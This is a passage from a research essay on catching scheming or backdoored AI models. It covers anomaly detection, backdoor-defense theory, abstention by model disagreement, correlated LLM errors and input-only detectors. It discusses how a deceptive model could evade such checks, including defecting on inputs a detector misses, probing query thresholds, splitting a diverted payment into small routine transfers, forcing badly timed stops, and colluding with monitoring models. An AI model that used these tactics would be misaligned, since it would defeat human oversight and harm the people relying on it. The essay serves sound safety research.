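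These detectors all look for unusual internal activity, as an easier substitute for looking for an explanation in the center's sense. Their failures therefore don't show that the original idea is wrong, only that the substitute isn't reliable enough to catch rare, serious defections.

### How much a name resembles a plan

Quirky models are a useful comparison because, like a scheming model, they behave well on the trusted data and then switch to another behaviour that they perform just as readily. But the researchers trained both behaviours directly, and a name in the prompt selects between them. A scheming model would have to work out from the whole situation that defecting would serve its goals, and the prompt might contain no obvious cue. Johnston and colleagues describe their set-ups as quite artificial and note that their models follow faulty rules rather than deceive anyone intentionally.

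Mallen and Belrose also mention a harder case that they didn't test. A model might always use a mechanism that agrees with the truth wherever people can check, rather than one that tracks the truth. Such a model has no honest mode to switch out of, because it already uses the mechanism that later deceives people on the trusted data. This case is close to the objection that a scheming model always acts for the same reason. Testing a model that switches when it sees Bob's name can't settle that objection.

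A real plan could be easier or harder to detect than a name. Planning around oversight probably takes more computation than recognising "Bob", which could leave a clearer trace. But if the model plans on every input, the same trace appears throughout the trusted data, and only the conclusion changes when it defects. A detector that looks for unusual activity overall could easily miss that change.

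The Alignment Research Center suggested some more natural tests that don't require anyone to plant a cue. For example, a language model may write a story in which a character gives a wrong answer. This might happen because the model lacks the information to answer correctly, or because it predicts the character would lie. A good detector that has seen only cases of ignorance should flag the lie.

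### A game between an attacker and a defender

Theory can address a question that these experiments leave open, which is whether any detector could succeed against an opponent who knows how it works. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this with a game about backdoors. A backdoor is a change that makes a function behave differently on a secret input, called the trigger. The game has four steps:

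1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a normal function f and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker builds a second function f*, which must differ from f on the trigger but may differ on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with a 50% chance, and has to say which it is.

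The defender can inspect the function in full and run it on other inputs, but doesn't have the other function to compare it with. In the analogy with scheming, f is a fully cooperative model and f* is a deceptive one. The trigger is an input on which the deceptive model defects.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of winning depends on how flexible the functions are. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the functions can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "flag every payment above a certain amount" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can flag or pass any single payment but can't flag a payment of $100 and pass one of $200. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. Defence is closely linked to learning,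 because the VC dimension also determines how many examples it takes to learn a function.

In the proof, the defender draws random inputs, records the suspect function's outputs on them and trains a new function to match. If the two functions disagree on the suspect input, this is evidence of a backdoor. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, each sample would contain about 200,000 inputs. About 82% of the samples would include none of the inputs that the attacker changed, and the defender would win at least 98.5% of the time.

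This exact procedure is far too slow for anything large. But if a class of functions has a fast learning algorithm, the defender can use it, so the class also has a fast defence. The converse isn't true, since Christiano and colleagues use an idealised source of random functions to construct a class that is easy to defend but hard to learn.

The defender can sometimes catch a backdoor without learning anything. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. If inputs are uniformly random, about one in a million reaches any particular answer 20 questions deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to involve a long path, so the defender can count the questions and reject the input if there are too many. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it examines how the function produced its output on this input. It is the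 closest thing in the theory to a test for unusual reasons.

Even a simple mechanistic defence can fail on slightly richer functions. Thomas Read found two logical formulas that disagree on only one input. On random inputs, each combination of values occurs at every step of the altered formula at least one time in eight. A defender who checked each step separately for rare events would find none, even though the whole computation contains a special case for one input.

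### When no fast defence exists

Christiano and colleagues prove that circuits of moderate size, which can carry out any reasonably short computation, can hide a backdoor from any fast defender. The proof relies on two standard assumptions from cryptography: that some calculations are easy to do but hard to reverse, and that a program can be scrambled so that no fast test can distinguish it from the scrambled version of another program with the same behaviour. The attacker scrambles both the normal function and the one with the backdoor. A fast defender who sees the function and the trigger can then detect the backdoor hardly any better than by guessing.

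Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction. A trained network would more plausibly be obscure in a looser sense, since researchers already struggle to reverse-engineer such networks. Overseers can also examine the training data and the whole training process, which the defender in the game cannot do. In the proof, a defender with the secret key the attacker used to build the function could easily find the backdoor.

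In the discussion of the Alignment Research Center proposal, Christiano raised the related question of whether there is always a fast way to tell which of two clearly different mechanisms a computation used to reach the same result. For example, one simple test for prime numbers checks whether dividing xⁿ by n leaves the same remainder as dividing x by n. Every prime passes, but so do a few other numbers, such as 561. There are fast ways to tell these numbers from primes, and in 2022 Christiano knew of no clear case where two mechanisms couldn't be told apart quickly. Scrambled programs aren't such a case, because a fast way does exist for anyone who can unscramble the program. However, it is hard to find, and overseers would face the same difficulty with an obscure model.

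### What changes if the model picks its own occasion

The game depends on the random choice of trigger. If attackers could choose the trigger themselves, they could easily hide a backdoor. Consider the class of functions that output 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knows the trigger before choosing either function can make the normal function output 1 on the trigger and the altered function output 1 somewhere else. The defender then almost always sees a function that outputs 0 on the input being checked, whether or not there is a backdoor, and can only guess. This class has a VC dimension of only 1, so with a random trigger the defender would win almost every time.

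Christiano and colleagues' guarantee is an average over triggers, but they acknowledge that nothing forces a deceptive model to defect on random inputs. In the example with a VC dimension of 1,000, the functions the defender trains could be wrong on up to 0.5% of inputs. Since there are only two possible outputs, a wrong prediction on the trigger agrees with the backdoor and counts as a vote to accept it. A random trigger rarely falls on one of these inputs, but a million inputs could include 5,000 of them, more than enough for all 20 defections.

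A scheming model can't freely choose when to defect, since it has to wait for inputs where defecting would advance its goals. If those inputs were unrelated to the ones that are hard to predict, on average only about 0.1 of the 20 would fall among the 5,000. But the two could well overlap, because valuable opportunities to defect may come in unusual, high-stakes situations, where it is also hard to predict what an honest model would do.

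Defence by learning has another weakness against a scheming model. In the game, the newly trained functions are honest on most triggers because the attacker inserted the backdoor after choosing the normal function. With a scheming model, training itself produced the deception. If overseers train new models in a similar way, those models may also be deceptive and vote to accept the defection.

Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about mechanistic defences, which could look for the computation that leads a model to conclude that it isn't in training. That computation would affect what the model does on the inputs where it defects, however it chose them. The game is also harsher on the defender than reality may be, because the attacker knows exactly how the defender works. A scheming model might know very little about the test, and so have no way of choosing an occasion when the test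 would miss its defection.

### Why the method doesn't exist yet

In 2022, Christiano expected that if the approach failed, it would most likely be because researchers couldn't define what counts as an explanation or couldn't find explanations for the behaviours that matter. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, the former researcher at the center describes both problems as unsolved. The center had nothing close to a working algorithm while the researcher worked there, which the researcher finds more worrying than any single theoretical obstacle.

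Even an easier version of the problem proved difficult. Suppose overseers have a trusted model that is too slow to use, and a fast model that they trained to give the same answers but that might be scheming. They want to detect when the fast model departs from what the trusted one would do, without running the trusted one. This version is easier because it is clear what counts as an anomaly. The center hoped to match parts of the fast model's reasoning with parts of the trusted model's. But the trusted model might be a chess program that searches every possible continuation, and the fast one a neural network that has learned to recognise good moves. They often choose the same move, yet the researcher can't imagine which parts of the network would correspond to parts of the search. Without such a match, it is unclear how to tell when the network plays a bad move on purpose.

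The test may also flag good behaviour because it is new. If the trusted data contain no attempted thefts, an AI that foils one keeps the diamond in the vault for an unusual reason, and the test may treat this like tampering with the cameras. The researcher expected false alarms whenever a robber used a somewhat different drill, while colleagues thought only something much stranger would cause them.

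The center's proposed remedy is to use several sensors. If an AI honestly guards the diamond and someone removes half of its actions, the diamond may disappear, but the sensors will still agree with one another. If the AI is faking the readings, removing half of its actions might leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault. The researcher thinks the idea is clever but sees several problems with it:

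- A plan with 30 actions has over a billion subsets to check, although a cleverer search might avoid checking them all.
- An AI could hire people to tamper with every camera, so that removing part of its plan stops all of the tampering or none of it.
- An honest AI might be protecting the cameras from a robber who wants to tamper with them. Removing half of its actions would leave some cameras unprotected, and the sensors would disagree even though the AI had done nothing wrong.

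The remedy also does little against a defection that the model doesn't need to hide. A model that expects to escape its overseers' control has no reason to fake the camera footage. The test can catch this model only by detecting that its reasons have changed, and the researcher doubts that anyone can define "the usual reason" narrowly enough to exclude the defection but broadly enough to include harmless responses to new situations.

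The Alignment Research Center suggests that false alarms may be acceptable when testing for deceptive alignment, since people can review the flagged cases. But the number of alarms would rise sharply whenever circumstances changed. Suppose a company switches to a new payment system and the test flags 20% of payments as unfamiliar, while people can review only 5% of all payments. If the company lets the rest through, a defection that the test flags has only a 25% chance of being stopped. That is well below the 53% needed to deter the model in the earlier example, so a model could wait to defect until the next change of system.

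## Does disagreement among several untrusted models expose a defection?

Overseers can look for a defection by giving the same input to several models and comparing their answers, without studying how the models work. If the payment agent diverts a transfer, a second model that reads the same invoice and has no part in the plan will name the supplier's account. The mismatch can trigger a query even though the agent isn't uncertain. The overseers don't need to know which model is honest, as long as at least one is honest whenever another defects.

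### Acting only when every hypothesis agrees

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, turned this idea into a precise rule for a system that learns as it works. The system receives inputs one at a time and must either answer each accurately or reply "I don't know", in which case it is told the true answer. It must be very unlikely ever to answer inaccurately, and it may decline only a limited number of times.

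One system that meets these conditions starts with a list of N hypotheses, one of which is right. If all the remaining hypotheses give the same answer, the system gives that answer. If any of them differ, it makes a query and crosses off every hypothesis that was wrong. The right hypothesis never leaves the list, so any answer that all the remaining hypotheses give is right. Each query removes at least one hypothesis, so the system makes at most N − 1 queries.

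For example, suppose the owner of a bar wants to predict fights. One patron starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain other patron is there to keep the peace, but the owner doesn't know which patrons they are. With ten patrons there are 90 possible pairs, so she has to say "I don't know" on at most 89 nights. If she instead memorised what happened with each group of patrons, she might have to say it once for each of the 1,024 possible groups.

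The limit holds even if an opponent chooses the inputs, whereas the backdoor defences needed a random trigger. However, a system that never guesses can need far more help than one that may make mistakes. Suppose a system has to learn which of 40 yes-or-no conditions must all hold for a payment to be valid. It can learn this with at most 41 mistakes if it guesses "invalid" when unsure, but it may need around a million queries if it never guesses.

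The rule also assumes that one hypothesis gives exactly the right answer every time. This is a problem if the right answer is whatever a trusted person would do, because she might approve a borderline payment one day and reject it the next.

### Copying a person whose choices vary

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, extend the rule to choices that vary. Their system, the imitator, learns to act as a particular person would. They call this person the demonstrator. Each hypothesis is a model of her that gives a probability for every action she might take. The imitator starts with a prior weight for each model, and after each query it shifts weight towards the models that gave her actual choice a high probability. It then handles each new decision in three steps:

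1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps the leading ones. A model stays if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and the models ranked above it.
2. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model gives to that action.
3. It uses the remaining probability to make a query, in which case the demonstrator chooses.

Suppose three leading models give the probabilities of paying and rejecting an invoice as (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9). The lowest probability for each action is 0.1, so the imitator pays with probability 0.1, rejects with probability 0.1 and queries with probability 0.8. If the third model drops out, the lowest probabilities become 0.8 and 0.1, and the query probability falls to 0.1. If the imitator averaged all three models, it would pay with probability 0.6, reject with probability 0.4 and never query.

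As long as the true model of the demonstrator is among the leading ones, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the demonstrator is to take it. If she would never divert a payment, the imitator won't divert one on its own either, even if every other model assigns a probability of 1 to her doing so.

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator in a simulation in which it replaced a travel agent who recommended restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation had four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant had a Michelin star. For each client, the agent chose each feature with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there were 531,441 possible models of her. A client would quit if the recommendations clearly departed from the pattern he wanted. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator queried the agent an average of 487 times, or for about 4% of the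 recommendations, and no client quit. The simulation guaranteed that one of the models was exactly right.

### What the theorems guarantee

Let w be the prior weight of the true model. The true model stays among the leading models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, which is 99% if w is 1% and α is 0.01%. Cohen and colleagues prove that if it does stay, the imitator's behaviour converges on the demonstrator's. Events that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely with the imitator in charge.

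They also limit how often the imitator asks for help. If θ is the probability of a query at each step and there are A possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most

A(24/w + 12)/α³.

This allows an unlimited number of queries but forces them to become rarer. For instance, if the query probability were 1/√t at step t, the imitator would make about 200 queries in its first 10,000 steps and about 2,000 in its first million.

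The guarantees are very loose. With two actions and the values of w and α above, the formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁵. Over 1,000 steps, the bound on unlikely events is uninformative unless the demonstrator's own probability of causing the event is below about one in 10 to the power of seven million. The bound is still useful for events she would never cause, because the imitator then has zero probability of causing them too. Cohen thinks much tighter bounds are possible.

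The theorems require the list to contain an exactly correct model of the demonstrator, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. Designers also have to set α well below w without knowing w. The result on unlikely events also requires an action to have the same consequences whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it.

Cohen announced the work on the AI Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021). The inner alignment problem is the risk that training selects a model with goals of its own. In a comment on the post, Koen Holtman gave an example that shows why α matters. A demonstrator stands beside the imitator with a hammer, ready to smash it if it misbehaves. The imitator has ten billion equally weighted models of her, and all but one of them behave well until she is distracted, then choose to kill her. If α is 1/10,000, the leading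 group has room for only 10,000 models, so the honest one has a one-in-a-million chance of being included. If it isn't, the leading models all agree and the imitator kills her without a query. It then queries the dead demonstrator, treats her silence as her choice, and learns to do nothing. If α is below one in ten billion, the honest model stays in the group and its disagreement triggers a query in time.

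### How many queries hidden defectors can cause

Paul Christiano pointed out that this safety could require an enormous number of queries. A hypothesis is malign if it would use its predictions to cause a catastrophe. Suppose the system faces N decisions and has N hypotheses, one right and the rest malign. On one decision, all the malign hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action and only the right one disagrees. On each of the other decisions, a single malign hypothesis disagrees with a safe action that all the rest recommend.

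On every decision, then, one hypothesis disagrees with all the others. A majority vote would get every decision right except the catastrophic one. The system can't tell which decision that is, so it has to query every time. If the hypotheses start with equal weights, the number of queries is 1/w. Christiano thinks w for a realistic model of a person is probably below 1 in 2^(10¹⁴).

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replied with a rule that needs far fewer queries if malign hypotheses have little prior weight. To keep it simple, she assumes that there are only two possible answers, 0 and 1, and that each hypothesis predicts one of them outright. Let d be a lower bound on the prior weight of the true hypothesis, and e an upper bound on the combined prior weight of all the malign ones. The system discards every hypothesis with a weight below d. For each input, it adds up the prior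 weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0, which gives p₀, and does the same for 1, which gives p₁. It then follows this rule:

- Answer 0 if p₀ > p₁ + e, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts 1.
- Answer 1 if p₁ > p₀ + e, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts 0.
- Otherwise, make a query and discard the hypotheses that were wrong.

If 0 leads by more than e, it would still lead without the malign hypotheses, so they can't have changed the answer. Kosoy assumes that a system without malign hypotheses would be safe, and under that assumption the rule is safe too.

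The number of queries has two parts. While the surviving hypotheses have a combined weight much larger than e, the system asks only if the two sides are almost equal. Each query therefore removes about half of the weight, and it takes about log₂(1/e) queries to bring the total down to around e. Every remaining hypothesis has a weight of at least d, so there are at most about e/d of them, and each further query removes at least one. The total is roughly

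log₂(1/e) + e/d.

Suppose e is one in a thousand and d is one in a million. The system needs about 10 queries to reduce the weight to e and up to 1,000 more to remove the remaining hypotheses, or about 1,010 in all. A system that acts only on unanimous agreement could need 999,999. The saving disappears in Christiano's example because e is almost 1 and d is 1/N, so e/d is about N again.

If the person's choices vary, a malign hypothesis can shift the probabilities slightly instead of predicting a plainly wrong answer. Christiano expects the number of queries to grow with the square of e/d in that case, which would raise the 1,000 above to a million.

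### Could malign hypotheses greatly outweigh the true one?

Whether Kosoy's rule is practical depends mostly on e/d. A common prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its description. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano gave a significant probability to e/d being 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He wouldn't be surprised if an honest version of a trillion-bit model needed 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one, a difference of 0.00000001%. The system might then need about 10³⁰ queries, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion queries a second.

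Cohen expects an honest model to have a shorter description than a treacherous one, because the treacherous model has to work out the right answer and also decide when to depart from it. Christiano replied that one part of a program can take longer to describe than the whole. For example, a short program might generate a detailed simulation of a person that would be very long if written out directly.

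*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a post from May 2021, also doubts that malign hypotheses are always more complex. A model that predicts people well already has to represent goals and plans, so it may need little extra description to pursue a goal of its own. Adding a short piece of code might even turn any honest hypothesis into a treacherous one. Nobody in the discussion could calculate e/d. In the post's view, the core of the problem is the lack of proof that malign hypotheses are more complex.

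### Would the defectors act together or apart?

A high e/d is less of a problem if the malign hypotheses defect at the same time. One query can eliminate a thousand of them if they all defect on the same input, but it takes a thousand queries if each defects on a different input.

Cohen expected many of the untrusted models to defect at the same moments, because defecting matters more at some moments than at others. They could wear the overseers down by defecting at different times, but no model has a reason to go first, because the early defectors would be caught and only those that waited would benefit.

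Christiano thought competent defectors would avoid moments when many others would defect. If the chance of discovery at the best moment is 99.99%, a defector does better to choose a less valuable moment with a lower chance of discovery. He argued that if people are willing to answer a billion queries and there are a billion competent defectors, the overseers should expect to lose at least as much as the billionth-best opportunity is worth.

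Cohen replied that the system makes a query whenever a leading hypothesis disagrees with the others, so a defection triggers one no matter when it comes, and the system doesn't have to guess in advance which moments are dangerous. This seems right as long as people answer every query. If they have a fixed budget for queries, or raise α when the queries become a nuisance, a malign hypothesis can have a better chance of success if it defects only after the others have triggered many queries.

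Evan Hubinger asked why the defectors couldn't coordinate. They can't communicate, so each would have to predict what the others will do. Cohen doubted that this would work, because a hypothesis that defects early benefits from the others' restraint as much as one that waits. He compared defecting early to picking fruit from a public tree before it ripens while everyone else waits.

Hubinger described hypotheses that copy the true one perfectly until it drops out of the leading group, and then defect together. Cohen answered that a low enough α prevents this. Copying also wouldn't help push the true hypothesis out. Two hypotheses that make identical predictions can't overtake each other, because their weights change in the same proportion. But if α is too high at the start, as in the hammer example, the true hypothesis may never be in the leading group.

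Another commenter, Ofer, suggested that defectors might help one another without any agreement. A deceptive model with only a 0.1% chance of taking control itself might prefer that another deceptive model do so. Cohen thought that most of them would have such different goals that they would hardly value one another's success. This argument is weaker for AI models trained on similar data, which might have similar goals. If overseers set models to watch one another, the models could also collude, for instance by ignoring each other's defections.

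### Does ordinary training give a set of hypotheses?

The theorems describe a system that keeps a long list of weighted hypotheses, whereas ordinary training by gradient descent adjusts a single network and ends with one model. Hubinger argued that this process finds the well-performing model that is easiest to reach. If that model is deceptive, the existence of an honest one does little to help.

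Kosoy suggested training many networks from different random starting points, or adding noise during training, and checking how far they agree. Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, and probably more so as they get larger. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* makes a similar objection. If each training run has an independent 10% chance of producing an honest model, 44 runs have a 99% chance of producing at least one. But if the runs all succeed or fail together, 44 runs have the same 10% chance as one, and running all the models takes 44 times as much computing power.

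The honest model also has to be accurate enough to stay on the list. In the noise-free version of the rule, the system discards it after one mistake, and the malign hypotheses can then agree on something harmful. An exact model of a person would avoid this, but the post estimates that a list long enough to include one might need at least 10¹⁰⁰ hypotheses. Overseers with a handful of real models could instead keep them all after a mistake. This would preserve the honest model's protection but remove the limit on the number of queries.

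Kosoy also proposed training a single network to decide when to query. It would be trained in a huge number of synthetic worlds, where an accurate prediction earns a small reward, overestimating the probability of an outcome brings a loss, and a query scores zero. If the real world is like one drawn at random from the same collection, the network can't distinguish deployment from training, so it can't wait for deployment to defect. Hubinger doubted that a network trained only in this way could compete with others. He argued that it would need real data, such as text from the internet, to be useful, which would reveal a great deal about whether it was still in training.

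### Is it safe to stop and ask?

Kosoy's argument assumes that making a query never turns a safe system into a dangerous one. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* describes this assumption as the most serious weakness of the approach. A malign hypothesis can't make the system act while the honest one disagrees, but it can disagree to make the system stop and query a person. It might do so when it expects the person to answer badly, or during a self-driving car's emergency manoeuvre. Christiano worried about a larger version of this failure, in which all the well-behaved AI systems stop at the same time.

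When a malign hypothesis forces a stop, the person's answer contradicts it, and in the noise-free version the system then discards it. But one badly timed stop could be enough to cause harm. Designers can't solve this by waiting for all disagreements to end before they deploy the system, because the rule limits the number of queries, not their timing. A malign hypothesis could agree with the others for years before it first disagrees.

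How much this matters depends on the task. A payment can usually wait an hour for someone to check it, so a forced stop does little harm. A car needs a safe default, such as braking gently, and its designers have to be confident that the default is safe in every situation where a malign hypothesis might trigger it.

Some attacks cause no disagreement. Kosoy noted that a series of actions can be dangerous even if a harmless hypothesis supports each one separately. A malign hypothesis could also attack through the physical side effects of running it, rather than through its predictions.

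### Different models, same mistakes

In practice, overseers would probably compare a few language models. Repeated runs of one model add little protection if its goal is stable, even under noise. Models from different companies are more promising, but they are often trained on the same text, and some are derived from the same earlier model.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues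 allowed for these shared features. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has said that the models are related.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for the fact that accurate models agree often just because both are right. If c is how often two models agree and c₀ is how often independent models with the same accuracy would agree, then

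CAPA = (c − c₀)/(1 − c₀).

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time on questions with four options. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 81% of questions and make the same mistake on another 0.3%. If they actually agree on 90%, their CAPA is about 0.46. The full version of CAPA uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also captures differences in confidence.

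Goel and colleagues then asked nine models to judge other models' answers without showing them the correct ones. The judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, even after allowing for accuracy. The largest Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from a larger, more accurate Llama model. A model reviewing another's work may therefore be most lenient when the two are similar.

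### Counting models overstates the evidence

Estimates from several models are less informative if their errors are correlated. If N estimates have errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces random error as much as this number of independent estimates would:

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.591 between small models making rough numerical estimates. Thirty estimates were therefore worth only about 1.65 independent ones, and adding more models could not raise this above 1.7. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reaches the same general conclusion for models that act as judges. As long as their errors stay positively correlated, there is a limit to how much independent evidence more judges can add.

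The average correlation between pairs of models doesn't show how often all the models fail at once. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and knowing whether one is wrong doesn't help you predict whether another is. The third model could be wrong only when exactly one of the first two is wrong, so all three are never wrong together. Or it could be wrong only when the first two are both right or both wrong, so all three are wrong together a quarter of the time. Each model's accuracy and the correlations between pairs are the same in both cases.

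This affects real models too. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), while a calculation based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2.3%. With only 17 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Chen counted these failures whether or not the models' answers matched, but a rule that requires agreement would still make a query whenever the wrong answers differed.

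An abstention rule can therefore work well even with a group of models that would vote poorly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. If a system acted only when all 15 models agreed, it would act on a wrong answer for at most 1.6% of the questions. It would also have to ask a person about every question on which even one model made a mistake the others didn't.

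Mixing different models helps, but less than it would if they failed independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reviews studies of AI-written software. In one, a majority vote among three versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another, mixing models gave less than half of the improvement expected from independent errors. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that copies of one model failed together especially often. Mixing different models removed this extra overlap, but the models still tended to fail on the same difficult cases.

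### From shared mistakes to shared defections

These studies measured honest mistakes, which are an imperfect guide to defections. Mistakes overlap partly because some questions are hard for every model. Suppose models never fail on half of the questions and fail on the other half 40% of the time. Each model then fails on 20% of all questions. Two models fail together on 8%, twice the rate expected if the failures were independent, even though neither influences the other. But a model may have an opportunity to defect on an easy task. An honest model should have no trouble copying the supplier's account number from an invoice, so it could expose the payment agent even if both make the same mistakes in advanced maths.

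On the other hand, models could share a goal without sharing many mistakes. Suppose one model in a group of five wants to divert a payment, and the other four each approve or reject it. If each of the four has an independent 50% chance of going along with it, the chance that at least one objects is 94%. If the four always make the same choice, the chance is 50%. With the earlier cut-off of 53%, the model would wait in the first case and defect in the second, even though each of the others is equally likely to go along with it in both.

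Overseers can make accidental agreement less likely by asking each model to propose the complete action rather than approve or reject one. Two unrelated defectors may both approve a bad transfer, because they have only two possible answers. They are very unlikely to name the same fraudulent account unless they share a goal or a plan. This works less well for open-ended tasks such as writing software, where two honest models rarely produce the same program and the overseers have to decide which differences matter.

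Choosing models with more varied origins also produces more queries. If five models each give an unusual answer on a different 1% of ordinary inputs, the system makes a query on about 5% of inputs, which is all that people could review in the earlier example. An older, weaker model might be less likely to share a newer model's mistakes or goals. But if it alone is wrong on 15% of ordinary inputs, requiring its agreement would send people at least three times as many cases as they can review.

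## Can a model defect past a detector that sees only the input?

An input-only detector compares each new input with a set of familiar ones, and the system makes a query if the difference is too large. The detector uses nothing that the governed model produces, so an invoice would get the same score even if the payment agent lied about its confidence or hid its plan perfectly. For the same reason, the score gives no information about what the agent will do with the invoice.

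### Measuring unfamiliarity

The simplest score is the distance from an input to the nearest familiar example. Another common score, the Mahalanobis distance, is the measure that the anomaly detector for quirky models applied to its probe readings: distance from the average, adjusted for features that normally rise and fall together. Suppose a detector describes each invoice by its total and its number of items. Let a and b be these two numbers, measured in standard deviations from their averages, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The squared distance is

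d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²)/(1 − ρ²).

If ρ is 0.9, an invoice whose total and number of items are both two standard deviations above average has a distance of about 2.1. An invoice with the same total but a number of items two standard deviations below average has a distance of about 8.9, because large bills for very few items are rare.

A density score instead estimates how common inputs like the current one are. For text, developers can train a separate language model on familiar inputs and measure the probability it assigns to each token of a new input. This resembles the token-probability score described earlier, but it measures how improbable the input is under a separate model rather than the governed model's uncertainty about its answer.

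The governed model can't change an input's score as long as it didn't write the input and didn't influence the detector's features or set of familiar examples. These conditions can fail in practice, because agents often read notes and files they wrote themselves, and some detectors use the governed model's activations as features.

### Which opportunities the detector covers

The model can still choose which inputs to defect on. The table shows what happens if a scheming model defects whenever doing so benefits it and the rule lets it act.

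| | Defection does not pay | Defection pays |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | The system acts, and the model behaves well | The system acts, and the model defects |
| **Unfamiliar input** | The system makes a query, which can prevent an honest mistake | The system makes a query, which prevents the defection |

Both cells on the right are dangerous, and the detector covers only the lower one. Suppose it flags 5% of a million inputs, and defection would benefit the model on 20 of them. If those 20 are no more unusual than the rest, the detector flags about one. If valuable opportunities tend to come in unusual circumstances, it might flag 14. A model that can't predict the score would then wait, because a 70% chance of being stopped is above the earlier 53% cut-off, but a model that can predict it would defect on the six inputs that weren't flagged.

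Predicting the score may not be very hard. The payment agent can recognize ordinary invoices, and each time the system stops it on a harmless invoice, it gets a little more information about the threshold. Overseers can make this harder by adding some queries at random.

An agent can also influence which inputs it receives. Suppose the payment agent wants to send $50,000 to an account that has never received a payment. A single invoice for that amount would probably trigger a query. The agent could instead add the account to the supplier list during a routine update and then pay it $1,000 at a time. Each input would look familiar when the agent acts on it. A detector that scored the agent's whole history might catch the pattern, but it would probably raise more false alarms because histories vary much more than single invoices.

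### Does the model need a cue?

The detector may cover more than this. Apart from chance, a model whose behaviour depends only on its input responds the same way to the same input. If it behaved well throughout training and defects now, something in the input has probably changed, such as the date or a sign that nobody is watching. A detector that picks up this change could stop the model whenever the cue appears.

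If the inputs haven't changed, defections should be about as common as they were in training. If overseers check a million inputs and find no defections, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about three in a million. This assumes that they would have recognised any defection and that new inputs come from the same source.

As in Xu's example of new dates, the difficulty is that inputs change in many harmless ways and overseers don't know which change the model uses as its cue to defect. A detector that treats new dates as unfamiliar would flag every invoice in January, while one that ignores dates would miss a model whose cue is a particular year.

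### Why common detectors miss unfamiliar inputs

Detectors can miss important differences even when nobody is trying to evade them. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticise a popular family of detectors that use a classifier trained only on familiar inputs. Developers can keep this classifier separate from the governed model, which then has no influence on the score. Some of these detectors measure how far an input's features (the classifier's internal description of it) are from those of familiar inputs. Others measure how unsure the classifier is about the input's label. Li and colleagues argue that neither quantity shows whether the input comes from a different distribution.

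Training doesn't push a classifier to learn features that don't help it separate its own categories. The researchers trained one on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, so their features overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance distinguished dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of only 0.537.

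To estimate the best that any feature-based detector could do, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, though a real detector wouldn't have the unfamiliar ones. Even with features from the largest model they tested, the classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95 on a difficult set of images. Ordinary detectors did worse, partly because they lacked the information needed to pick out the useful features. When the researchers used the unfamiliar images to select the most useful features, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best features for one kind of unfamiliar image made the detector worse at finding other kinds. Overseers who don't know a scheming model's cue likewise can't tell which features would best detect it.

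Detectors that measure the classifier's uncertainty can fail in both directions. They can reject a familiar photograph because it shows two objects and the classifier is unsure which to name, or accept an unfamiliar striped pattern because the classifier is quite confident about it. In tests of 14 image models, detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

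Several proposed improvements didn't solve the problem:

- Combining distance with uncertainty helped on some datasets but not on others.
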